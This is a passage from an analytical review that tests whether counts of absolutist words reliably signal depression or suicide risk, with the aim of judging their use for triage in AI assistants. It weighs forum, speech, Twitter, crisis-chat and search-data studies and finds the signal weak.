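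Negative emotion words separated the depression forums from the controls better than absolutist words did, but they did not separate depression from suicidal ideation at all. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone describe negative emotion words as less common on the suicidal ideation forums than on either the anxiety or the depression forums, but their figures show a clear difference only from the anxiety forums. That difference may be partly due to how LIWC works, because its negative emotion category includes its anxiety words, which people on an anxiety forum naturally use often.

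Death words separated the suicidal ideation forums from the controls with a *d* of 8.08, far better than absolutist words did, and separated them from the depression forums three times as well. Al-Mosaiwi still concludes in the thesis that absolutist words were better markers than any LIWC list, which is defensible for someone studying how people think. Death words are common on suicide forums because death is their topic, just as anxiety words separated the anxiety forums from the controls with a *d* of 10.04. Absolutist words aren't tied to the topic in this way, so their frequency is the more interesting finding.

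If a user writes about wanting to die, an assistant has no need to infer it from "always" and "completely". Absolutist words would help triage if they added information beyond what the person openly says, but the forum study does not show whether they do. The groups still differed in their use of absolutist words after Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone controlled for negative emotion words, pronouns and LIWC's "certainty" words, but the researchers left death words and swearing out of that analysis.

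The difference that remained was also small. The test used individual members, and its result (*F* = 20.6, with 3 and 3,860 degrees of freedom) means that group membership accounted for about 1.6% of the remaining variation in absolutist words. Without controlling for other words, the figure is roughly 9%, based on the published means and standard deviations. The test is strict because the certainty list resembles the absolutist list, so controlling for it removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure. Still, other simple counts seem to provide much of the same information about a person's group as absolutist words do.

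Swearing, like absolutist words, was more common in the depression forums than in the control forums, and more common still in the suicidal ideation forums. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone think the two kinds of words serve the same function. Someone might write "I'm completely sick of this" or replace "completely" with a swear word, and either word adds as much force as possible. If that is right, the index may measure emphasis as well as absolutist thinking.

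Age could also explain some of the difference in swearing and absolutist words, if the suicidal ideation forums attracted younger users. Al-Mosaiwi notes elsewhere in the thesis that young people give more extreme answers on questionnaires, and they may well write more emphatically too. Only one of the 19 control forums was specifically for young people. Moderators may also tolerate more swearing on some sites than on others.

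### Why recovery forums stayed high

People on the recovery forums felt better, and their posts had more positive emotion words than those of the controls or of any group in the main study. Yet their absolutist index was 1.31%, about 70% of the way from the control average to the depression average. The person-level effect between recovered and depressed members was only 0.15, which gives an AUC of about 0.54, hardly better than chance.

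Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone suggest that absolutist thinking may be a lasting vulnerability, present both before and after an episode of depression. They also mention the "scar hypothesis", that the illness itself lastingly changes how a person uses language. On either account, the index would stay high for months or years after a crisis had passed, and an assistant that relied on it would keep treating a recovered person as though they were in danger.

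The content of the posts suggests a more ordinary explanation. People who write about recovery often describe how bad things used to be and encourage others with phrases such as "never give up". Both would raise the count of absolutist words without revealing much about how the writer thinks now. People who stay on a depression forum after they feel better may also differ from those who leave, perhaps because they are still partly unwell. Researchers would have to follow the same people from illness into recovery to separate these possibilities, but the forum study compared different people at one time.

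### Unknown members and single snapshots

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone acknowledge that they knew little about the people they studied. They could guess that women post on Mumsnet and young people on a student site, but they could not confirm anyone's age, sex or reasons for writing. One person might have posted under several names. Nobody had a clinical interview, so the study cannot show how many people on the depression forums had depression, or how many on the suicidal ideation forums were in immediate danger.

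The suicidal ideation group also matters most for triage, and it consists of 368 people from four sites. The researchers acknowledged that these sites might seem less conventional than the others. When they left out each of the four in turn, the forum-level effect against control stayed between 3.85 and 4.41, so the result does not depend on any one forum. But this check would not detect a peculiarity that all four shared, such as younger members or a blunter style.

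Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone also did not track individuals over time. They left that to later research, though they thought it could be even more useful in the clinic than comparing groups. A difference between people need not hold within one person. Skilled typists, for example, type faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Likewise, people with suicidal thoughts could use more absolutist words on average than others, even if no individual's count rises as a crisis approaches. Bauer and colleagues have since applied the word list to the speech of individual people.

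## Tests on people whose depression was reported or measured

Posting on a depression forum is weak evidence that someone is depressed. A diagnostic interview, in which a trained interviewer works through the criteria for the illness, is much stronger evidence. Questionnaires fall in between. On a common one, the PHQ-9, people rate how often nine symptoms have troubled them over the past two weeks, for a total score from 0 to 27. Some researchers look for people who have publicly announced a diagnosis. This makes it easy to collect a large sample but hard to check whether the people in it are ill.

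### Absolutist words in recorded speech

Bauer and colleagues used diagnostic interviews in a study of 144 German speakers, in three groups of 48 matched for age, gender and education. One group met the criteria for major depression. Another had subclinical depression, which the researchers defined as a PHQ-9 score of at least 5 without a diagnosis. The third scored below 5 and reported no history of depression. A second rater watched a tenth of the interviews on video and agreed closely with the original diagnoses (kappa = 0.84).

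For two weeks, a study phone prompted each participant in the morning, around midday and in the late afternoon. Each time, they said aloud how they were feeling, how they were coping with it and how they would like to cope. They then rated their depressed mood on an 11-point scale. Finally, they spoke a thought that might cheer them up and repeated it twice. On average, they responded to 39 of the 42 prompts.

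Over the two weeks, absolutist words made up 2.12% of what the clinically depressed speakers said and 1.60% of what the never-depressed speakers said. The standard deviations among individuals were 0.98 and 0.79. Calculated the same way as for the forums, the person-level effect is about 0.58, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. With only 48 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.0.

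In the forum data, the person-level effect for depression against control was 0.52. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's finding therefore seems to hold for people with a proper diagnosis, in another language and in speech, but at the modest size it had among individual forum members. The effect was not much larger even though these speakers each made dozens of recordings, while most forum members had written a few hundred words. If noise in short texts had been hiding a large difference between individuals, that difference should have appeared here.

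The subclinical group's index was 2.03%, which did not differ significantly from that of either other group. The gap between subclinical and clinical depression was tiny, with an effect size of about 0.1, while the gap between subclinical and never-depressed speakers was about 0.5 and narrowly missed significance. One reading is that the index rises with the first symptoms and then levels off. If so, it might help to tell people with some symptoms from people with none, but triage based on it would rank someone with mildly low mood alongside someone who needs treatment.

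The tone of the recordings separated the groups much better than absolutist words did. Bauer and colleagues' neural network classed an average of 19.7 recordings per person as negative in the clinical group, 11.3 in the subclinical group and 5.3 in the never-depressed group. The effect size is about 2.1 between the clinical and never-depressed groups, with an AUC of 0.94, and about 1.1 between the clinical and subclinical groups. The researchers had asked people how they felt, so depressed people could be expected to give gloomier answers, but the absolutist words came from the same answers and were far less informative about who was depressed.

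Two features of the study make the difference in absolutist words harder to interpret. First, the transcripts included the cheering thoughts, so someone who said "Everything will be fine" and repeated it twice presumably added three absolutist words to the total. Part of the index may reflect how people encourage themselves. Second, just over half of the clinical group had another disorder, most often an anxiety disorder, while nobody in the never-depressed group did, so the extra absolutist words could come from anxiety as much as from depression.

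Separating depression from anxiety takes a larger and more varied sample. Stade, Ungar and colleagues interviewed 486 people about recent changes and difficulties in their lives for *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns* (2023). Of these, 228 were in a major depressive episode, 273 had generalised anxiety disorder, and some had both. According to the University of Pennsylvania, where the researchers worked, the features relatively specific to depression were the words "I" and "my", words for sadness, and a lack of positive emotion.

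### People who announce a diagnosis

Bathina and colleagues looked for depressed people on Twitter by searching for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". They removed jokes and quotations by hand, then collected up to 3,200 recent tweets from each of the remaining 1,207 people. For comparison, they used 8,791 random users with accounts of similar age. They discarded every tweet containing "diagnos" or "depress" so that the diagnosis statements could not affect the result.

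In the depressed group, 16.7% of tweets contained at least one all-or-nothing phrase, compared with 13.9% among the random users. With millions of tweets, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, with a ratio of about 1.2. If 10% of all tweets came from people with depression, about 12% of the tweets containing an all-or-nothing phrase would come from them.

Some other distortions had much larger ratios. Personalising phrases, which take the blame for things ("all my fault"), were 2.4 times as common in the depressed group, and emotional reasoning phrases, which treat a feeling as proof ("because I feel"), were 2.3 times as common. But these phrases are rare. Emotional reasoning appeared in about five of every 10,000 tweets by depressed users and two of every 10,000 by the others, so a program looking for it would usually find nothing. All-or-nothing phrases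 have the opposite weakness, because nearly everyone uses them often.

Bathina and colleagues left organisations' accounts out of their final analysis, which covered 1,035 depressed and 7,349 random users. The ratio for all-or-nothing phrases dropped to 1.13. They also compared individuals in this analysis, but only on the whole list of 241 phrases. On average, 23.2% of a depressed user's tweets matched the list, against 17.3% of a random user's, a person-level effect of 0.56. The difference appeared in every age group, so the depressed users' younger age alone does not explain it. The effect was weaker among older users, at 0.71 for those aged 18 or under and 0.30 for those aged 40 or over. Software guessed these ages from the users' profiles.

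Public statements about depression are an unreliable way to decide who is depressed. In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) studied 1,006 Twitter users who had filled in questionnaires about their mental health. A program trained to recognise users whose questionnaire scores indicated depression had an AUC of only about 0.57. Another program, trained on the same users and tweets to recognise those who had used depression-related keywords, had an AUC of 0.83. Only half of the users who had tweeted those keywords scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, so the second program had mostly learned to recognise people who talk about depression.

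Bathina and colleagues' method is stricter than a keyword search, and deleting the tweets about depression removes the most obvious circularity. But people who disclose a diagnosis publicly probably write differently in other ways from people who keep it private. Kelley and colleagues point out that someone who reveals a diagnosis on Twitter is not trying to hide it, and is unlikely to be among the undiagnosed people automatic detection is supposed to find. Similarly, a user who tells an AI assistant about their depression has already supplied the information a crisis gate is meant to infer.

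### Predicting questionnaire scores

Kelley and colleagues' main aim was to predict how severe each person's symptoms were. They ran a year of each user's tweets, retweets and likes through LIWC, fitted a model to 70% of the users and tested it on the other 30%. The model accounted for 2.5% of the variation in depression scores. A version given each user's age and gender, but with scrambled language data, accounted for 3.9%. Replacing the scrambled data with real language data raised that to 4.5%. None of the ten language features most closely related to depression measured absolutism or certainty.

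The model was not specific to depression either. When the researchers applied it to other questionnaires from the same people, it predicted generalised anxiety (4.1%) and schizotypy (3.5%), a tendency towards unusual beliefs and experiences, better than it predicted depression. This fits the forum results, in which several conditions were associated with a raised absolutist index. An assistant might not need to identify the condition if it could detect distress of any kind, but the signal here was too weak for that too.

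O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues (2025), in *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, asked 218 Australian adults for eight kinds of text over nine weeks. The participants copied out real text messages and wrote imaginary social media posts, diary entries and essays about an emotional issue. They also described themselves, their friends and a picture, and wrote a letter inviting a friend to join them on holiday. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four task sequences to separate the effect of each task from the effect of those before it. They scored all the texts on 113 LIWC-22 features.

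All-or-none words did not correlate significantly with depression scores in any of the eight tasks or in all the texts combined. They were among the more useful features only in a model of anxiety, which explained just 3% of the variation in anxiety scores. The depression models that used all the features explained at most 8% of the variation in depression scores. The broad cognition category, which includes all-or-none words, did correlate with depression in the combined texts (*r* = 0.24). But its "cognitive processes" subcategory, which excludes those words, correlated almost as strongly (*r* = 0.22), so they probably don't explain the correlation.

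No other feature marked depression consistently across the tasks, and results varied even when people repeated the same task. In four rounds of imaginary social media posts, the correlation between sadness words and depression was 0.18, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.05. O'Dea and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model built on people's Facebook posts performed poorly on text messages by the same people. None of these studies used conversations with an AI assistant, and there is little reason to assume that a marker found in other settings would work there.

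The result for all-or-none words does not contradict the forum study. Everyone in the Australian trial had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety when they joined, so the researchers were testing whether language varies with severity among people who are already unwell. Bauer and colleagues had found near-identical figures for clinical and subclinical speakers, which gave little reason to expect that it would. The researchers could also have missed a correlation much below 0.2, because testing so many features at once required a strict threshold for significance.

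Much of a crisis gate's job, though, is to tell severe distress from moderate distress. A word count also cannot help when someone is too upset to write. Participants in the trial could decline a task by reporting that they felt too distressed to complete it, and those occasions had to be left out of the analysis.

Al-Mosaiwi's thesis reports a null result for the 19-word list itself. A research clinic had asked 206 young people aged 12 to 18 to imagine and write down how 20 ambiguous situations would turn out. Some had symptoms of anxiety or depression as strong as patients', although nobody had assessed them for a formal diagnosis. For each situation, Al-Mosaiwi pooled this group's answers into one text and everyone else's into another. The index averaged 0.82% in the first group's texts and 0.83% in the others. The share of negative emotion words did differ, at 5.6% and 4.0%.

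Al-Mosaiwi compared pooled texts, so the study gives no person-level effect. The statistical test also ignored that the texts came in pairs about the same situation, which made it less sensitive. A paired test would still be unlikely to support the prediction, because the averages were almost equal and the tiny difference was in the opposite direction.

Al-Mosaiwi proposes that the effect disappears when people answer a specific question instead of writing freely. This cannot fully explain the result, because Bauer and colleagues' speakers also answered set questions. However, those speakers were talking about their own current feelings, while the young people were describing imagined events. If the topic makes the difference, that is a problem for using the marker in an AI assistant, since much of what people type to one concerns recipes, homework or code.

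### The same person at different times

All these comparisons are between different people. A triage gate might instead check whether a user's language has become more absolute than usual. Bauer and colleagues could test this idea because they had three recordings a day from each speaker, each with a mood rating.

As expected, speakers with a higher average index reported more depressed mood, with ratings about 0.3 points higher on the 11-point scale for each additional percentage point. Within the same person, the relationship reversed in recordings with a negative tone, where each additional percentage point went with a depressed-mood rating about 0.04 points lower. Neutral and positive recordings showed no clear relationship. These figures are converted from the published coefficients, which treat the index as a fraction between 0 and 1.

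The researchers had predicted the opposite, so they examined whether absolutist words predicted later mood. They found no effect at the next prompt, but each additional percentage point of absolutist words predicted a depressed mood score about 0.02 points higher two prompts later and about 0.01 points higher three prompts later. Bauer and colleagues describe the delay as 12 to 24 hours, although the second prompt after a morning recording came the same afternoon. Depressed mood did not predict how many absolutist words people would use later.

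Some researchers suggest that absolutist language is a way of managing emotion that helps at first but does harm later. Someone who says "Everything went wrong today" avoids thinking about what exactly went wrong. That may bring some relief, but it does not solve the problem. Similarly, memory research has found that depressed people often recall their past in vague, general terms, and some psychologists think this protects them from painful details.

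The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is fragile:

- The immediate effect appeared only in negative recordings, whereas the delayed effect is an average over all recordings, so the two halves of the reversal do not describe quite the same thing.
- The researchers devised the delayed analysis after seeing a result they had not expected.
- A positive tone also predicted a slightly more depressed mood two prompts later, which the theory of short-term relief does not obviously explain.
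- The reversal held only for certain words, such as "ganz", which can mean "whole" but also "quite". Others, such as "absolut", went with a more depressed mood both immediately and later.

Taken at face value, the reversal means that a gate meant to detect current depression would use the index the wrong way round. Suppose a user's messages normally have an index of 2%, and the gate opens at 5%. One evening the user writes a gloomy message with an index of 7%, so the gate opens. Bauer and colleagues' estimates imply that this user feels about 0.2 points less depressed than when writing an equally gloomy message at the usual 2%, which would not open the gate. By the next day, the user's mood would be about 0.1 points worse than it would otherwise have been.

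Differences of that size are too small for anyone to notice. They are also averages, so they don't rule out that a burst of absolutist words is a bad sign for a particular user. But they give a designer no reason to treat such a burst as an alarm. A gate could in principle use the delay by checking on the user the next day, but the expected change in mood is so slight that there would be almost no reason to check on that user rather than any other.

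In the same recordings, tone revealed far more about the speaker's mood than absolutist words did. Depressed mood was almost half a point higher with negative recordings than with neutral ones. The current mood rating was an even better guide to mood in the near future, so an assistant would learn more about a user's mood the next day by asking how they feel. One extra point on that rating predicted 0.24 extra points two prompts later, about as much as an increase of 11 percentage points in absolutist words.

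Bauer and colleagues also tested whether the index could predict the severity of depression at the end of the fortnight, which an interviewer rated on the Hamilton scale. Each additional percentage point on a speaker's index went with a score about 1.4 points higher. After the researchers adjusted for the score at the start of the fortnight, the figure fell to 0.2 and was indistinguishable from zero. Severity barely changed, with the clinical group's average going from 14.8 to 15.3, so the later score was easy to predict from the earlier one and there was little change for the index to predict. Even so, nothing in this study suggests that counting absolutist words would improve on a recent measure of a user's depression if an assistant already had one.

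Longer studies have not found a reliable signal of change either. O'Dea, Boonstra and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between linguistic expression in blog content and symptoms of depression*, followed bloggers for 36 weeks, sending them the PHQ-9 every fortnight and collecting their posts over the same period. Of the 153 people who signed up, only 38 supplied both questionnaires and posts. The researchers used an older version of LIWC with a "certainty" category that includes "always" and "never". Bloggers who used more certainty words tended to be more depressed, with a rank correlation of 0.39. With 204 correlations calculated in such a small sample, only those above 0.56 stood out from chance, though 0.39 would be a respectable effect if it were real.

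The researchers then built a model from the features that predicted depression most reliably across people: third-person pronouns, words about the present, quantifiers such as "few", and tentative words such as "maybe". Its predictions correlated with the bloggers' average depression scores at 0.44. When the researchers used group-level models to follow each blogger from one fortnight to the next, the correlations scattered around zero.

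This was a weak test, since only two people completed all 18 questionnaires and most people's scores did not vary much. The final set of features did not include certainty words, so it provides little evidence about them. But the model could rank people to some extent and still failed to detect when an individual got worse.

Kelley and Gillan (2022), in *Using language in social media posts to study the network dynamics*, studied a larger sample of 946 Twitter users, who recalled the dates of any depressive episodes in the past year. Eight of the nine language features examined were associated with the current severity of depression. However, people's use of depression-related features did not change significantly between their depressed and well periods. This fits the idea that the features reflect a lasting style more than a passing state, as does the high index on the recovery forums.

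In the table, only the figures from Bauer and colleagues are person-level effects for absolutist words. The other studies measured related words, pooled their participants' answers or combined many language features.

| Study | Sample | Measure of depression | Text | Person-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues | 48 clinically depressed and 48 never-depressed German speakers | Diagnostic interview | Spoken answers about mood | *d* = 0.58 |
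| Bauer and colleagues | 48 subclinical and 48 never-depressed German speakers | PHQ-9 and interview | Spoken answers about mood | *d* = 0.51, not significant |
| Bathina and colleagues | 1,035 depressed and 7,349 random Twitter users | Public statement of a diagnosis | Tweets | *d* = 0.56 for all 241 phrases; not reported for all-or-nothing phrases |
| Kelley and colleagues | 1,006 Twitter users | Questionnaire | A year of tweets, retweets and likes | *r* = 0.16 for all language features together |
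| O’Dea and colleagues, 2025 | 218 Australian adults with symptoms | PHQ-9 | Eight kinds of writing | No significant correlation for all-or-none words |
| O’Dea and colleagues, 2021 | 38 bloggers | PHQ-9 | Blog posts | Rank correlation of 0.39 for certainty words, not significant after correction |
| Al-Mosaiwi | 206 people aged 12 to 18 | Symptoms, without a formal diagnosis | Written answers about imagined situations | Not available; no difference between pooled texts |

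## Whether absolutist language marks suicide risk

In the United States in 2018, 10.7 million adults seriously thought about suicide, 3.3 million made a plan and 1.4 million made an attempt, according to official figures quoted in *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* (ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues, 2026). More than 40,000 Americans die by suicide in a typical year. So for every person who made an attempt, about eight had serious suicidal thoughts, and for every death, more than 200 did. Even with a perfect test for suicidal thoughts, triage would still have to identify which of the people who have them are most likely to act on them.

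The choice of comparison group also matters. When researchers compare suicidal people with healthy volunteers, almost any sign of misery will look like a sign of suicide risk. A triage gate needs signs that also distinguish suicidal people from people who are depressed but not suicidal.

### Rigid thinking in suicidal patients

In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Neuringer gave hospital patients who had attempted suicide a test called the semantic differential, in which people rate concepts on seven-point scales between opposites such as "good" and "bad". Al-Mosaiwi reports that these patients made more extreme judgements than the controls and set opposing concepts further apart. But patients with psychosomatic illnesses also scored higher than healthy people, and Neuringer concluded that dichotomous thinking was common among emotionally disturbed people in general.

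Later comparisons with other psychiatric patients gave mixed results. In *The Semantic Differential as an Indicator of Suicidal Behavior and Tendencies*, Blau, Farberow and Grayson tested 313 people and judged the semantic differential inadequate for telling suicidal from non-suicidal patients. In *Field Dependence and Dichotomous Thinking in Patients who Have Attempted Suicide*, Schmidtke reported no difference in dichotomous thinking between people who had made an attempt and psychiatric controls. However, in *The Thinking Processes in Suicidal Women*, Neuringer found that a dichotomous thinking style was more common in women whose suicidal behaviour was more dangerous.

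Laboratory tests of mental flexibility provide somewhat better evidence. Al-Mosaiwi describes a 2005 study in which Marzuk and colleagues compared suicidal patients with depressed patients who were not suicidal, the comparison that matters for triage. One of their tests was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out the rule for matching cards. The suicidal patients did worse, even after the researchers allowed for age, IQ, severity of depression and previous attempts. Keilp and colleagues (2001) argued that flexibility also distinguished people who had made more dangerous attempts from those who had made less dangerous ones. However, Schotte and Clum (1982) found no relationship between rigidity and suicidal thoughts in 65 students, although those with suicidal intent were worse at solving problems.

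Al-Mosaiwi takes the card-sorting result as a sign that an "absolutist and rigid perspective" separates suicidal people from depressed people. This goes well beyond the result, because someone can be slow to find a new rule without writing "always" or "completely" more than other people do, and Marzuk and colleagues did not count words.

In *Dichotomous thinking as a sign of suicide risk on the TAT* (1998), Litinsky and Haslam studied something closer to ordinary language. They compared stories that suicidal and non-suicidal patients made up about ambiguous pictures in the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), and coders looked for dichotomous statements. By Al-Mosaiwi's account, statements that contrasted two complete opposites were more than twice as common among the suicidal patients. Weaker forms, such as extreme statements without an opposite, were no more common.

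This is the best clinical evidence linking suicide risk to all-or-nothing thinking in language, but it is hard to apply to a word count. The 19-word list can miss this kind of opposition, as it did with the man who thought he was either a good father or "no father". A lone "always" or "completely" doesn't contrast two extremes, so it may be closer to the weaker forms that did not differ between groups. The suicidal patients also told shorter stories, so a counting program would have less text from the people who most need to be identified.

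Fekete's 2002 forum study cannot establish whether absolutist language marks suicide risk, because its journalism controls probably differed from the suicide forum in mood as well as topic. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's larger study included depression forums, but its person-level effect for suicidal ideation was only 0.34.

### Absolutist phrases in crisis chats

People who contact a suicide helpline resemble the users a gate is meant to find. Ten Thij and colleagues analysed 71,148 chats from 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, recorded between July 2017 and June 2021. They translated Bathina and colleagues' list of 241 distorted phrases into Dutch, producing 265 entries, and measured the share of messages containing at least one. All-or-nothing phrases appeared in 13% of help-seekers' messages and 7% of counsellors' messages.

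Counsellors are an imperfect control group because their training may teach them to avoid distorted language, and they spend much of a chat asking about someone else's life. The largest difference was for personalising phrases, which help-seekers used 20 times as often as counsellors. The Dutch entries for this distortion include the everyday phrases for "because I" and "because my", which counsellors have little reason to write. Ten Thij and colleagues doubt that self-reference explains their results, since earlier research found that pronouns did not account for the higher rate of these phrases in depressed people. But that research compared depressed Twitter users with other Twitter users, and both groups had reason to write about themselves.

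The Dutch all-or-nothing list includes "alleen", which means both "only" and "alone", so a message from someone who says they are alone counts as all-or-nothing thinking. The researchers also point out that counsellors may echo a help-seeker's wording to build rapport, which could have shrunk the difference.

They also compared the chats with tweets by 4,829 people in Dutch cities and with 230 million sentences from Dutch websites. The figures below combine all 12 kinds of distortion.

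| Sample | Share of messages, tweets or sentences with a match |
|---|---|
| Help-seekers, average per chat | 22.8% |
| Counsellors, average per chat | 13.5% |
| Twitter users, average per person | 19.2% |
| Sentences from websites | 20.8% |

The effect size between help-seekers and counsellors is 0.94, but most of it comes from how rarely counsellors use these phrases. Between help-seekers and Twitter users, the published table gives a Cohen's *d* of 0.031. That figure probably has a misplaced decimal point, because the published averages and standard deviations give about 0.3, and the same calculation reproduces the table's other two effect sizes. An effect of 0.3 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58.

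Ten Thij and colleagues call the rate among help-seekers "exceptionally high", which is hard to reconcile with a difference of two percentage points from ordinary web text. But the comparison may understate the marker's usefulness, because chat messages are often very short and so less likely to contain a match. Help-seekers were also more likely than Twitter users to have very high individual rates.

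The researchers had wanted to use less suicidal help-seekers as controls, but the questionnaire that people fill in before a chat did not separate low from high suicidality well enough. Their study therefore cannot show whether ranking people by these phrases would put the most urgent first. They also did not examine whether anyone's language changed during a chat.

Other studies of counselling chats tend to repeat the claim about absolutist words without testing it. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, which analyses chats with children and adolescents, cites earlier work linking these words to suicidality. *Predicting Mental Health Status in Remote and Rural Farming Communities* describes 21 language measures for text counselling in Australia, but none is specific to absolutist words, and its outcomes do not include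 suicide.

*Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* describes word lists for crisis chats that are based instead on theories of suicide. One theory emphasises the feeling of not belonging and perceived burdensomeness, which is the belief that others would be better off without you. The user in the opening example who thought people "would manage quite well without me" expressed that belief without using any absolutist words.

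### Suicidal thoughts in speech and interviews

Studies of speech also offer little support. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* compares recordings, averaging 71 words each, by veterans with and without suicidal thoughts. The suicidal veterans used more superlative adverbs, a class that includes "most", but this accounted for less than 1% of the variation. No language feature remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. "Certainly" was among the words most typical of suicidal recordings, but so were "month", "old" and "knees", so the list may mostly reflect chance and the topics these veterans discussed. The groups also did not differ in their use of positive or negative emotion words.

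*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* reports an attempt to distinguish suicidal thoughts from depression itself. Past-tense markers, verbs and prepositions stood out in answers to a question about suicide. The researchers suggest that prepositions may reveal a concrete plan because they convey place, time and direction. If they are right, details about where and when are a better sign of danger than an emphatic "never", and an interviewer can ask for them directly.

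The same article compares its findings with a systematic review of 75 studies, which did find that people with suicidal thoughts used more intensifiers and superlatives. These categories only partly overlap with absolutist words, though many researchers treat the finding as evidence about them. "Very" is an intensifier and "best" is a superlative, but neither is on the 19-word list. For suicidal behaviour, the review reported a different pattern, with more pronouns, nouns and prepositions and *fewer* modifiers. Intensifiers are a kind of modifier, so the review gives no sign that the language of suicidal thoughts simply grows stronger as people come closer to acting. The evidence for each feature is also limited. For example, only one of the 75 studies had reported the result for prepositions.

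### Search words and suicide rates

Adam-Troïan and Arciszewski (2020), in *Absolutist Words From Search Volume Data Predict State-Level Suicide Rates*, used deaths as their outcome. They worked with Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in a given place and period relative to other searches. For each of the 50 US states and each year from 2004 to 2017, they added up the figures for the 19 absolutist words and compared the total with the state's suicide rate. In simplified form, their model was:

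suicide rate = *a* + *s* + *b* × search index + *c* × year + error

Here *a* is a constant, *s* is a state's difference from the average, and *c* accounts for the national rise in suicides over the period. The coefficient *b* was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). It barely changed when the researchers adjusted for known influences on suicide, including each state's economic output per person.

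The article mistakenly interprets this as 22% more suicides for each one-standard-deviation increase in the search index. Because 0.22 is a standardised coefficient, it means that such an increase goes with a suicide rate 0.22 standard deviations higher. If state rates averaged, for example, 14 deaths per 100,000 people with a standard deviation of 4, the difference would be 0.22 × 4, or about 0.9 extra deaths per 100,000, a rise of roughly 6%.

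The search index also predicted the following year's suicide rate, with a coefficient of 0.16. A higher suicide rate, however, predicted slightly fewer absolutist searches a year later (−0.09). Adam-Troïan and Arciszewski suggest that suicide may have reduced the number of depressed people searching, but it kills roughly one American in 8,000 each year, far too few to alter a state's search habits. This unexplained result is a reason for caution about the first one. The researchers also preferred the model that predicts suicide from searches because it had a lower AIC, a measure of how well a model fits its data with a penalty for complexity. But AIC can't show which direction is right, because the two models predict different outcomes.

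Even a sound correlation across states would be weak evidence about individuals. In a state of a million people with a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000, 140 people die by suicide in a year, while the index pools the searches of everyone who uses Google. If a recession led some people to type "everything" and "never" more often and drove others to suicide, the index and the suicide rate would rise together even if none of the 140 had typed an absolutist word. Statisticians call inferring individual behaviour from group figures the ecological fallacy.

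The index also ignored what the searches were about, so "full episodes", "whole chicken" and "all flights to Denver" would all add to it. Adam-Troïan and Arciszewski chose not to filter by context because they held that absolutist language indicates depression and suicidal thoughts whatever the topic. That assumes much of what the study set out to test. Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues criticise most Google Trends research on suicide for relying on terms that researchers picked, and instead collected search terms from 196 mental health patients who had looked up suicide online. *Rethinking suicide related searches and their association with suicide rates* reports that even explicit searches had no consistent association with suicide rates in Indonesia and Australia.

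A follow-up in *Scientific Reports*, *Using absolutist word frequency from online searches to measure population mental health* (Adam-Troian, Bonetto and Arciszewski, 2022), did not measure suicide. The researchers compared an index of absolutist words in online searches with surveys of depression and anxiety during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over 20 weeks in the UK, the index correlated with depression at 0.83 and with anxiety at 0.68. All three fell over that period, which would itself make them correlate. Once the researchers removed the trend, the correlation was 0.61 for depression and −0.50 for anxiety. In France, the index again correlated with depression, but its link with anxiety was not significant. In the forums Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone studied, by contrast, anxiety and depression had the same average index.

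The pandemic raised the search index by an estimated 3.2% in France, 3.7% in the UK and 4.9% in Japan. Adam-Troian and colleagues attribute such increases to worsening mood, and give the example of someone who asks whether an airport is "totally" shut down. But people in a lockdown also have practical reasons to ask whether all schools or all shops are closed. On the Dutch helpline, where users were in distress throughout, the monthly rate of distorted phrases hardly changed between 2017 and 2021.

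### Attempts and deaths

Suicide notes offer evidence about people who went on to act. *Suicide in Italy*, a review, describes many notes as expressing black-and-white thinking through words such as "always" and "never". But people also use these words in love letters and resignation letters, so the notes need to be compared with other kinds of writing. In a 2021 article that ten Thij and colleagues cite, Leavitt, Hong and Walker reported less distressed language in suicide notes than in blogs about depression, suicidal thoughts and cooking. They did not count absolutist words specifically, but their result suggests that language does not necessarily become more dramatic as danger grows. The Italian review also describes some notes as calm and organised.

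Literary evidence is weaker still. Wedding (2000) found dichotomous thinking in the poems of Anne Sexton, who died by suicide, but one poet's work cannot show how common it is in the work of poets who did not die by suicide.

No study appears to have shown the absolutist index rising before a suicide attempt. The closest research examines whether people start talking about suicide, which is a different outcome. *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?* describes a study by De Choudhury and colleagues of people who moved from discussing mental health in online forums to expressing suicidal thoughts. It mentions greater self-focus and poor interaction with the community as signs of this shift.

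Adam-Troïan and Arciszewski acknowledge that the severity of suicidal thoughts can vary greatly from one day to the next, which yearly search figures cannot capture. If the absolutist index mainly reflects a lasting style, as data from the recovery forums suggest, it would miss these changes too.

Suicide is hard to predict even with a measure of hopelessness that researchers have tested against deaths. Al-Mosaiwi calls hopelessness the most reliable feature of suicidal ideation and describes it as both absolutist and clearly negative. *Relationship Between Hopelessness and Ultimate Suicide* reports on 1,958 psychiatric outpatients who filled in the Beck Hopelessness Scale, 17 of whom later died by suicide. Of those 17, 16 had scored 9 or above, and patients with such scores were 11 times as likely to die by suicide as the rest.

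Those two figures are enough to work out how many patients the scale flagged. If *H* is the number who scored 9 or above, then:

16 / *H* = 11 × 1 / (1,958 − *H*)

This gives an *H* of about 1,160, or 59% of the patients. The positive predictive value was therefore 16 out of 1,160, about 1.4%. A clinician could use the scale to decide which patients to question further, but not to predict who would die. The patients were at a psychiatric clinic, where suicide is much more common than among general users of an AI assistant.

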